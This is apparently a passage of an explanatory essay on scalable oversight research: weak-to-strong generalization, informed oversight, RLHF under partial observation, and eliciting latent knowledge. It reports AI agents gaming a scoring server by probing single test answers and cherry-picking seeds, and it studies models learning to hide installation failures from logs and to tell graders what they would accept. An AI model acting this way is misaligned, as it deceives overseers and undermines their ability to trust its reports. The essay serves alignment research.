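The confidence loss lets the student hold on to its own opinion. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and let r be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The student then trains towards the target

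(1 − α)w + αr

instead of towards w. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

### What wrong labels can teach

The kernel K, which earlier described the faulty channel between model and overseer, here gives the probability K(x, h) that the supervisor assigns the label h to an item that looks like x to the student. If a share q of such items are labelled "yes" and the student gives "yes" the probability p, the usual training penalty averages −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. With unlimited labels and enough capacity, the student therefore learns K, which describes the supervisor's behaviour and may differ from the truth.

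The student's accuracy depends on how it turns these probabilities into answers. If it draws answers at random with the probabilities in K, it is right exactly as often as its supervisor. If it always gives the more likely label, it is right wherever the supervisor is usually right and wrong wherever the supervisor is usually wrong.

Suppose the overseer in the faulty-channel example labels a large amount of code using its own impressions, which are right 70% of the time. The labels match the model's own signal in 75% of cases, so the model learns to follow that signal and is right 90% of the time. This is its ceiling, so the PGR is 1. The same happens under the other three ways the two signals could be related, because the signals agree more than half the time in all of them.

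The flips in that example were random. Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more harm. Suppose the student can already distinguish questions whose true answer is "yes" from those whose true answer is "no", but has to learn from the labels that this is the distinction the overseer wants. On 80% of the questions, the supervisor is right with probability 0.75. On the other 20%, perhaps because they contain a popular misconception, it is right with probability only 0.2. The mix is the same for both true answers. The labels are then right in

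0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 64%

of cases. The student's result depends on whether it can recognise the misconception questions.

| What the student can distinguish | How it answers | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers and misconception questions | Copies the label frequencies | 64% | 0 |
| True answers and misconception questions | Gives the likelier label | 80% | 0.44 |
| True answers only | Gives the likelier label | 100% | 1 |

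A student that can distinguish the misconception questions from the rest learns to repeat the wrong answers that the supervisor usually gives to them. If the student cannot distinguish them, it learns to give the true answer to every question, because 64% of the labels overall match the true answer.

Recognising the misconception is a redundant observation in the sense used earlier, because it tells a student that already knows the answer nothing more about the subject and only helps it predict the supervisor. A student that can't recognise the misconception knows no less about the subject, and it averages the supervisor's predictable mistakes with a larger number of correct labels.

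This kind of ignorance helps only if most of the labels are correct among the questions that the student cannot tell apart. If misconception questions made up 60% of the total, only 42% of the labels would be right. The student that could not recognise misconception questions would get every question wrong, while the student that could would still get 40% right. With more than two possible answers, the correct one only needs to be the most common label. For example, a chess supervisor that picks the best move 30% of the time and each of seven other moves 10% of the time can still produce a perfect student.

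### Mistakes that the student can predict

A weak model that always chooses its most likely answer gives the same label, right or wrong, each time it reads the same text. A student that could compute everything the weak model computes could therefore predict every label, and K would contain only zeros and ones. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should then make the student imitate the weak model perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The weak model's mistakes act as noise only for a student that does not predict them, either because it has seen too few examples or because its features do not fit them.

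Several of their experiments test this directly. In one, the student was a linear classifier that used features from a larger model to answer science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its labels exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead made equally accurate labels by flipping a random selection of the correct answers, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

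Another experiment made the supervisor's labels trivial to imitate by adding each label to the text of its question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The labels did not change, so the drop came entirely from making them easier to predict.

In the main experiments, students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of the agreement was on wrong answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This may be because large language models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

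The confidence loss can also help the student keep a right answer it already has to a misconception question. Suppose the student begins with the right answer, and an answer counts as "yes" when its probability is above 1/2. The labels give the right answer a probability of 0.2, so the training target gives it 0.2(1 − α) + α. With plain training (α = 0), the target is 0.2 and the student switches to the wrong answer. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.6 and the student keeps the right answer, as it does for any α above 0.375.

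But the loss preserves wrong answers in the same way. On an ordinary question, the labels give the right answer a probability of 0.75. If the student starts with the wrong answer and α is 0.5, the target gives the right answer a probability of only 0.375, and the student keeps its wrong answer. Raising α gradually reduces this risk because the student trains on the labels alone at first. Still, the method works best when the student's own answers are better than the labels. This fits the finding that the method helped greatly when a large student had a very weak supervisor, but made small students slightly worse.

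### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the benefit of imperfect imitation into a theorem. They considered a student that predicts numbers and trains to minimise its average squared distance from the supervisor's predictions. The distance that remains after training is the *misfit*. The theorem states that

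student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth. The more the student fails to match its supervisor, the more it must have improved on it.

This requires that the truth is among the functions the student can learn, and that those functions form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Training then finds the point in the set closest to the supervisor. The lines from this point to the supervisor and to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could move slightly towards the truth and get closer to the supervisor as well. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

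The misconception example satisfies these conditions if the labels are probabilities. The supervisor gives the true answer a probability of 0.75 on ordinary questions and 0.2 on misconception questions, so its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.178. A student that can distinguish only the true answers gives them a probability of 0.64, for an error of 0.36² = 0.1296. The misfit is 0.8 × 0.11² + 0.2 × 0.44² = 0.0484, exactly the difference between the supervisor's error and the student's. A student that recognises misconception questions has no misfit, so its squared error is the same as the supervisor's. It improves from 64% to 80% only when it rounds its probabilities to definite answers, which squared error does not capture.

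When Charikar and colleagues trained networks on artificial data and on the chemical properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. This suggests choosing among several supervisors by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and using the student with the smallest result. In a test with eight supervisors and a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fats, this rule picked the best student. That student's error was 1.07, above the 0.90 that the formula gave, because the theorem's conditions held only approximately. Applying the rule also requires some correct answers, which are needed to calculate each supervisor's error.

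An overseer cannot tell from misfit alone whether a student is more or less accurate than the labels it was trained on. When the stronger network instead supervised the weaker one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. The student disagreed with its supervisor because it could not represent the truth.

The original theorem covers only squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to the loss usually used to train language models for classification. They also weakened the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

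### When further training does harm

A student that can imitate its supervisor's mistakes may not do so right away. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then began to fall before it had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but they could identify the peak only by using correct answers. On the language benchmarks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of this gain.

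*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains this pattern in a simplified model of image recognition. Each image contains a patch of noise and two cues about its category, each either easy or hard to learn. The weak supervisor can learn only the easy cues. In the paper's simulation, 40% of images had only easy cues, 30% had one of each kind, and 30% had only hard cues. The supervisor guessed on the last group, so it was right about 85% of the time overall.

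Images with one cue of each kind let the student learn what the hard cue means, which its supervisor hasn't learned. The supervisor labels these images correctly because of the easy cue, and about 75% of all images with a hard cue end up with correct labels. With enough data, a student whose training stops early provably gives the right answer even for the training images with wrong labels.

With 75 training images, the student in the simulation memorised the noise and did about as well as its supervisor. With 2,000, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fit the wrong labels. This decline was observed but not proved to be inevitable. In another test, on altered images of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better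 with 2,500, although results varied between runs by similar amounts.

Too many labels can do harm even if the student has no advantage over its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a supervisor and a student that use the same kind of linear model and the same training rule, and both train to completion. The student does better than the supervisor only if the number of labels is within a certain range. With too few, it learns too little of what the supervisor has learned, and with too many, it also absorbs the noise in the supervisor's predictions. If the student has more features than the supervisor, extra labels can help or harm, depending on whether labels or features are scarcer. The paper notes that in large experiments with language models, gains also eventually disappear as a weaker model supplies more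 labels.

Other analyses agree on the main points. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the student as a filter that removes noise left over from the supervisor's training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits for classification and advises against training too long on weak labels. It also finds that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated.

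### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

An overseer choosing between sources of labels can do better with a less accurate one, as the misconception example shows. A student trained on labels that were 64% accurate reached 100% accuracy because the mistakes looked random. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time but always wrong about a type of question that the student can distinguish from the others, the student ends up 90% accurate too.

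Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that learn linearly, for example by training only the last layer of a network. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and therefore *inherits*, and a part that it cannot represent, and therefore *filters out*. Let A be the error that the student would have even with correct labels, because some of the truth is beyond what it can represent. In the simplest case, where training finds the student's best fit to the labels,

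student's error = A + inherited error,

gain over the supervisor = filtered error − A.

When the student can represent the whole truth, A is 0 and the gain equals the misfit. In the misconception example, the student inherits 0.1296 of the supervisor's squared error of 0.178 and filters out the other 0.0484.

Suppose A is 0 and one supervisor has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 9, for a total of 10, while another has an inherited error of 4 and no filtered error, for a total of 4. The first supervisor's student has an error of 1 and the second's has an error of 4, so a rule that gives the most weight to the supervisor with the smallest total error would favour the wrong one.

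The overseer can't use more unlabelled examples to find out which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai show this with two worlds that the overseer can't tell apart without true labels. Each item has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v. In world A the truth is u/2 + v, and in world B it is −(u/2 + v). The items, the supervisors' predictions and the resulting students are the same in both worlds, but the errors are very different.

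| Average squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on the best mixture | 2 (5/8 weight on supervisor 1) | 2 (5/8 weight on supervisor 2) |

A student trained on supervisor 1's predictions makes worse predictions than supervisor 1 in world A and better ones in world B. Using the best mixture for one world in the other gives an error of 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in either world, and without true labels no method can guarantee a lower expected error in both.

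The truth in world B is the negative of the truth in world A and is never zero, so a single accurate label would show which world is the real one. Real cases are less simple, but a small number of true labels can still be enough. With m supervisors and n true labels, the expected error from choosing the wrong mixture is at most v²k/n, where v² is an upper limit on the average squared value of a true label and k is the number of independent ways in which the resulting students differ. Since k is at most m − 1, it is at most 4 for five supervisors, however many features the student has.

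True labels would also solve the problem in the misconception example. Without them, labels that are wrong 80% of the time look the same as labels that are right 80% of the time on questions with the opposite answers. If the overseer carefully checked 100 random questions, about 20 would involve the misconception, and the supervisor would have mislabelled about 16 of those. A student that recognises these questions could then reverse their labels and answer every question correctly.

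Some experimental evidence supports combining weak labels with correct ones. Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear readout on correct answers, without changing the large model itself, and reached 72% accuracy on a selection of language benchmarks. When they first fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, the same kind of readout reached 78%. A model fully fine-tuned on correct answers reached 82%. The weak labels had made the relevant knowledge easier to extract, even though many of them were wrong.

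The results in *Accuracy Is Not Value* depend on squared error and linear learning, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data. The paper does not show how often the most accurate supervisor is a poor choice in practice.

### AI agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had nearly closed the gap between a student and its ceiling on one dataset. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small public Qwen models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

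Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. The researchers gave the agents different and deliberately vague starting points. Without these, the agents soon converged on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, amounts to estimating the kernel K separately for each item. It first uses several prompts to find which answer the untrained student favors. It then estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies with features such as the supervisor's confidence and its agreement with the student. It combines the two into a corrected label using Bayes' rule, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the process with the improved student. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the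 text. A third, with a PGR of 0.93, relies partly on consistency checks that need no labels.

The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the resulting PGR, which a server computed from those answers. The 0.97 therefore does not show what an overseer could achieve with weak labels alone. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this access made the test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. As the two-worlds example shows, even a little information about the truth can reveal which way of using weak labels is best, and the agents had a great deal. An overseer of a superhuman model would not have such a server for the questions that matter most.

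The agents also exploited the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

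Tests on new tasks are therefore more informative than the headline figure. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chatbot answers and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human result on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

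A larger-scale trial of the Bayesian label-correction method brought no clear gain. The researchers used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, on data about which answers people find helpful. The result improved by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences badly, because they asked for an immediate choice between A and B without letting the model reason first. They tried only one method, so the trial provides little evidence about the others.

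### Would it work for a human and a superhuman model?

In all of these experiments, the tasks were within human reach, because the researchers had to be able to check the students' answers. This may have made the experiments too easy. Large language models are trained on text written by people, which contains correct answers to many of the test questions or to very similar ones. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage*. A student trained on many good explanations of science may need only a hint that the overseer wants correct science answers. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might instead come from its own experience, and no human text would show it what a correct answer looks like.

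In the chess experiment, the models had already seen many games by strong players. Some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this drop, because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with what the student could already do.

The same researchers tried to remove the leakage with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that scored 56.6% accuracy on their test. The students were newer networks pretrained on images without category labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen correct answers before. This partly answers the objection, but people can easily recognise the categories in these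 pictures, and it is uncertain whether the result would carry over to concepts that no human understands.

Humans may also be able to label only the easier cases reliably. Models trained on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

The students in these experiments also had little reason to know how a small language model goes wrong, whereas a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has seen human misconceptions, biases and oversights many times. Such a model is more like the student that recognises the misconception questions than the one that ignores the pattern. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think, and they warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic. Larger students copied fewer mistakes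 in their experiments, but those mistakes came from small models, so the trend may not hold for human mistakes.

Leakage and unfamiliar mistakes make the measured gains larger than they would be with a human overseer. The derivation from K also assumes that the student passively learns whatever the labels reward. Burns and colleagues likewise assume that a model has no long-term goals of its own before fine-tuning, and so no reason to deceive its overseer. Even without such goals, a model that can predict its grader's mistakes scores better in training by repeating them than by answering correctly.

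## Graders who cannot observe what they ask about

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the name *informed oversight* for the problem of rewarding a model without giving it a reason to exploit its grader's mistakes. *Informed oversight*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the problem using a party A, which produces an output, and a party B, which rewards A with B's estimate of the output's value.

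If B knows at least as much as A, A cannot predict whether B's estimate of an output's value will be too high or too low. The reward A expects for each output equals the value A expects it to have, so A earns the most reward by doing its best work. If A knows something that B doesn't, it may be able to predict which outputs B will overrate, and then it earns more reward by producing those.

B may be unable to evaluate A's output even if B is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing it that B never had. In one of the article's examples, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. B cannot tell a picture with a message from one without, so B must give both the same reward. In another, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits only part of the solution, and B cannot tell whether that part fits any complete solution. A can fix the Sudoku problem by submitting the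 rest of the solution. The picture problem is harder, because A could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but has no short proof that a picture contains none.

### What a score can reward

These examples follow from a general limit. Suppose the model sees x and gives the answer a, and the overseer sees h and awards the score S(a, h). The model doesn't know h, so the score it expects is

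Σₕ K(x, h) S(a, h).

The state does not appear in this sum. The model's signal matters only through its row of the kernel K, which lists how likely the overseer is to see each h. If two signals have the same row, a given answer has the same expected score after both, so the same answers are best. This holds for any scoring rule, even if the two signals have opposite implications for the state.

In the following example, the model knows exactly what is wrong with a piece of code, but the overseer only skims it. As in the earlier examples, the overseer's impression is right 70% of the time, whether the code is good or bad.

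| What the model found | Share of all code | Is the code good? | Probability that it looks good to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1/2 | Yes | 70% |
| A subtle fault | 1/6 | No | 70% |
| An obvious fault | 1/3 | No | 10% |

The overseer can reward the model for distinguishing obvious faults from everything else. But if any score based on the overseer's impression rewards the model more for reporting a subtle fault than for hiding it, that score also rewards the model more for falsely reporting a subtle fault in flawless code than for saying there is none.

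When the rows differ, the overseer can learn about the state without observing it. In the faulty-channel example, the overseer has the same impression as the model with probability 3/4. Suppose the overseer asks the model for the probability f that the overseer's impression will be favourable, and rewards it with 1 − (f − o)², where o is 1 if the impression is favourable and 0 if not. This is a *proper scoring rule*, so the model maximises its expected reward by reporting its true probability. A model with a favourable signal forecasts 75%, and one with an unfavourable signal forecasts 25%. The forecast reveals the model's signal, so the overseer's verdicts can become 90% accurate, even though the impression that determines the reward is right only 70% of the time.

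For this to work, the overseer must form its impression without being swayed by the forecast, and must know how the two signals are related. If the signals' errors were independent, the same model would forecast 66% or 34%. More generally, the overseer can recover the model's belief about the state if signals with the same row always imply the same belief. That condition fails in the table above, where a 70% forecast leaves a 75% chance that the code is good and a 10% forecast means it is bad. Approving only code with the higher forecast is still an improvement, because it is right in 5/6 of cases.

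Rows that differ only slightly give the model little reason to be accurate. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes compensating with larger penalties, citing Jeremy Bentham's principle that punishments should grow as they become less certain. If a forbidden action gains the model 1 and the overseer detects it once in 1,000 times, a penalty of 2,000 makes the expected result −1. But the penalty is useless if the overseer flags permitted actions just as often. A model that learns by trial and error would also commit about 1,000 violations, on average, before its first penalty.

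### Which evidence is best for eliciting beliefs

*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) examines what payments can reveal in general when a principal cannot check an analyst's study but has some independent data. The principal pays according to the analyst's report and those data. The paper proves that such payments can reveal the probabilities the analyst assigns to the possible data, and anything that follows from those probabilities, but nothing more.

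Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of patients a new drug works for. A pharmaceutical company has studied this, and the regulator can test the drug on one random patient. A quadratic payment like the one above gets the company to report its average estimate. But one test can't distinguish a company that is certain the drug works for half of all patients from one that thinks it is equally likely to work for everyone or for no one, because both give the test a 50% chance of success. Testing a second patient would distinguish them, because the first company gives a 25% chance that both tests succeed and the second gives 50%. No finite number of tests can reveal the company's median estimate or the value it considers most likely.

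The principal sometimes needs very little data to learn what the analyst believes. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and the principal will see the number of one random tank. For any m, consider a payment of 1 if the number is at most m, −m if it is exactly m + 1, and 0 if it is higher. On average this pays 1 if there are at most m tanks and 0 if there are more, so its expected value is the probability the analyst assigns to there being at most m tanks. Because this works for every m, the principal can use the number of a single tank to elicit the analyst's entire belief about how many tanks there are.

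Sources of evidence can also be ranked by the beliefs they can be used to elicit. Azrieli and colleagues show that this ranking is closely related to Blackwell's, which places one source above another if a kernel turns the first source's table into the second's. For elicitation, any matrix that does this is enough, even one with negative entries. A source that is better in Blackwell's sense is therefore always at least as good for elicitation, but a noisy source can also be as good as a noiseless one. For example, a clinical trial that gives the true result 90% of the time and a coin flip otherwise can be used to elicit exactly the same beliefs as a perfect trial.

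The negative entries correspond to payments that cancel out the noise. Suppose the overseer's impression, which is right 70% of the time, errs independently of the model, and the overseer wants to pay 1 for a correct verdict on the code and 0 for a wrong one. It can pay 1.75 if the verdict matches its impression and charge 0.75 if it does not. A correct verdict then earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. The alarm that sounds for 30% of bad code and never for good code would also work, if its misses are independent of the model's errors. The Blackwell order does not rank the alarm against the overseer's impression, but they are equally good for eliciting a belief about whether the code is good or bad.

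The payments become very large as the overseer's accuracy approaches 50%. At 51%, the overseer would have to pay 25.5 for a match and charge 24.5 for a mismatch, and at 50% no payment works. A more serious problem is that the correction assumes the overseer is equally likely to err whatever the model has found. In the table above, the overseer's impression is 70% accurate overall for both good and bad code, but code with a subtle fault looks good 70% of the time. A model that has found such a fault therefore earns 1 on average for wrongly calling the code good and 0 for correctly calling it bad.

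### Raters who see part of what happened

The usual way to train chatbots, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses this kind of score. Human raters compare pieces of a model's work, and developers train the model to produce what the raters prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study what happens when raters see only part of the work. For instance, a user may rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot read.

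In their model, a rater sees a record o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened. If G(s) is the true value of the events s, the record is worth

v(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

to the rater. The rater prefers o to o′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(v(o) − v(o′)))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. With enough comparisons, the standard algorithm learns v up to a constant, and the model trains to produce records with a high v. The *apparent value* of a policy is the average v of its records. It equals the true value plus the average amount by which raters overestimate the work, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it.

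Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and leads raters to overestimate its work more. It shows *overjustification* if it leads raters to underestimate its work less but achieves less of value. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

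The paper proves that deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must occur if the same events always produce the same record and the policy that looks best is not truly the best. Compared with the best policy, the one that training selects appears more valuable but is truly less valuable. Overestimation minus underestimation is therefore higher for the selected policy, so raters either overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

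In the main example, a model has installed graphics drivers on a user's computer and must decide whether to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, a failure that appears in the log −4, and a hidden failure −5. If the log shows only the drivers, the model may have stopped or hidden a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see such a log. The table shows the average results for two combinations of suspicion and the chance that an installation succeeds.

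| Policy | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, the best policy is to install and log errors, but the rater values a silent log at −2 and a logged failure at −4, so the model learns to hide failures. This deceptive inflation happens whenever suspicion is below 5/6. Higher suspicion stops it but may cause the other problem. With a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, the model should stop, but stopping looks like hiding a failure. The model therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a logged failure looks better than a silent log. Simulated agents trained on this example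 switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted.

Raters could avoid both mistakes if they knew the policy. If they knew that the model always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, they would realise that a silent log means failure. The paper shows that the apparent value equals the true value when raters know the policy exactly and update by Bayes' rule, but calls these conditions unrealistic. The policy also changes throughout training, so raters would have to keep adjusting.

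Another remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what raters can see and what they infer from it. Even then, the algorithm can't learn some preferences from their choices. If CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the model used the command to hide errors. A rater who thinks both cases are equally likely would make the same choices if each success were worth 11, or if a success with errors hidden were worth 21 and a normal success were worth 1, because the average is 11 either way. An algorithm that chose the second set of values would train the model to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater and unlimited comparisons.

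The feedback fixes the values G up to a constant only if no other change to G leaves every v(o) the same. The researchers call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*. A second example, where a model installs Python and then a package called NumPy, has no ambiguity, but standard training goes wrong there too. A trusting rater assumes that a quiet log means success, so the model learns to skip NumPy. A suspicious rater doesn't assume this, so the model learns to print long success messages that the user doesn't want.

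Lang and colleagues tried their correction on four cases, two from each example, in which standard training had failed. It fixed both NumPy cases and one CUDA case, though they attribute the CUDA success to luck. In the other CUDA case (the left half of the table), the model still hid errors. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake about values. A harder problem in practice is that people do not form beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer, so developers would have to model something simpler, such as the features of the outcome that the rater cares about.

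### The diamond in the vault

The raters in these examples judged actions. An overseer could instead ask the model directly whether the installation failed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this possibility with the example of an AI system that runs the defences of a vault containing a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The system's internal model of the vault may represent the theft, but the owner sees a diamond either way. Whether the diamond is there is a *latent variable*, a fact that the questioner cannot observe.

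The owner could train an additional part of the system, a *reporter*, to answer questions using the system's internal state. The training questions would come from situations where the owner is sure of the answer. An honest reporter, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a direct translator, reports what the system's internal state represents. A *human simulator* gives the answer that the owner would reach from the camera images. Both answer every training question correctly, but if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, only the honest reporter says that the diamond is gone. No score based on the camera images can favour the honest reporter in that situation, so the owner has to hope that the reporter stays honest outside the situations where its answers could be checked.

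*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this problem. It represents the model, its surroundings and its grader with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which facts affect which others, what each decision-maker can see, and what earns a reward. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most likely. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. The paper shows that if a model's observations determine the answer and the model is capable enough, its honest answer is also the truthful one. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a reasonable way to train for honesty.

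The grader, however, can reward only answers it judges correct. An *evaluation simulator* is a model that gives the answer the grader would judge correct, whatever the model believes. It is a more general version of the human simulator, since the grader may also be a machine.

If graders make *learnable* mistakes during training, every model that gets the best possible training score is an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1). A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the grader's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose a model judges whether code is correct. It is 95% sure that a snippet contains a bug, but it knows that the engineer grading its answers approves such snippets 80% of the time. Answering "correct" earns the reward with probability 0.8 and "incorrect" with probability 0.2, so the dishonest answer earns more reward on average. Random mistakes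 do not have this effect, for the same reason that randomly flipped labels did not mislead the student in the earlier labelling example.

Theorem 5.2 assumes a grader who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In the paper's example, which is again about code, an engineer labels every training snippet correctly but would miss the subtle bugs in code written to fool a reviewer. A model that says whether the code is correct and a model that says what the engineer would say both get perfect scores in training, but they give different answers about the deceptive code. If the training method is *indifferent* between models that score equally well, it may therefore produce the second model, an evaluation simulator, instead of the first, which is honest.

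Rewards that make honesty optimal for each answer would not remove this problem. Friedl and colleagues point out that research on scoring rules takes people's goals as given and assumes they are paid each time. Training instead shapes the model's goals, and developers want it to keep answering honestly after deployment, when nobody rewards individual answers.

### Is training indifferent?

The "impossibility" in the title is that of being certain a training method will produce an honest model. Theorem 5.2 does not state how likely an evaluation simulator is, and its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. If a method might produce any model with a perfect training score, and one such model is dishonest, then the method might produce a dishonest model. The paper defines indifference partly by what developers know, so a method counts as indifferent between two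 models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

Real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others with equal scores. They start from a particular network, change it in small steps and tend to find some solutions before others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which neural networks learned simpler patterns first. If a large language model already represents whether statements are true, then "say what is true" may be simpler to learn than "say what this engineer would believe". The weak-to-strong experiments, in which students corrected some of their supervisors' errors, give some support to this possibility.

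Simplicity could also favour the simulator, since models trained on human writing already have much of what they need to predict human opinions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that honest reporting might be more complicated, because the reporter would have to translate the system's representation of the world into human concepts. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

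A few bad labels might outweigh even a strong initial preference for honesty. As a rough illustration, suppose that training works like Bayesian updating and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the honest policy. Suppose also that the honest policy assigns a probability of 1% to each of the grader's learnable mistakes, while the simulator assigns 99%. Each such mistake in the training data then divides the odds by 99, so after two the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the simulator. Correct labels on which both policies agree leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. To favour the honest policy, the training data needs correct labels for cases that would normally have fooled the grader, which might require expensive investigation. But a model could also learn to simulate the more careful investigators, and would then be wrong only where they would be.

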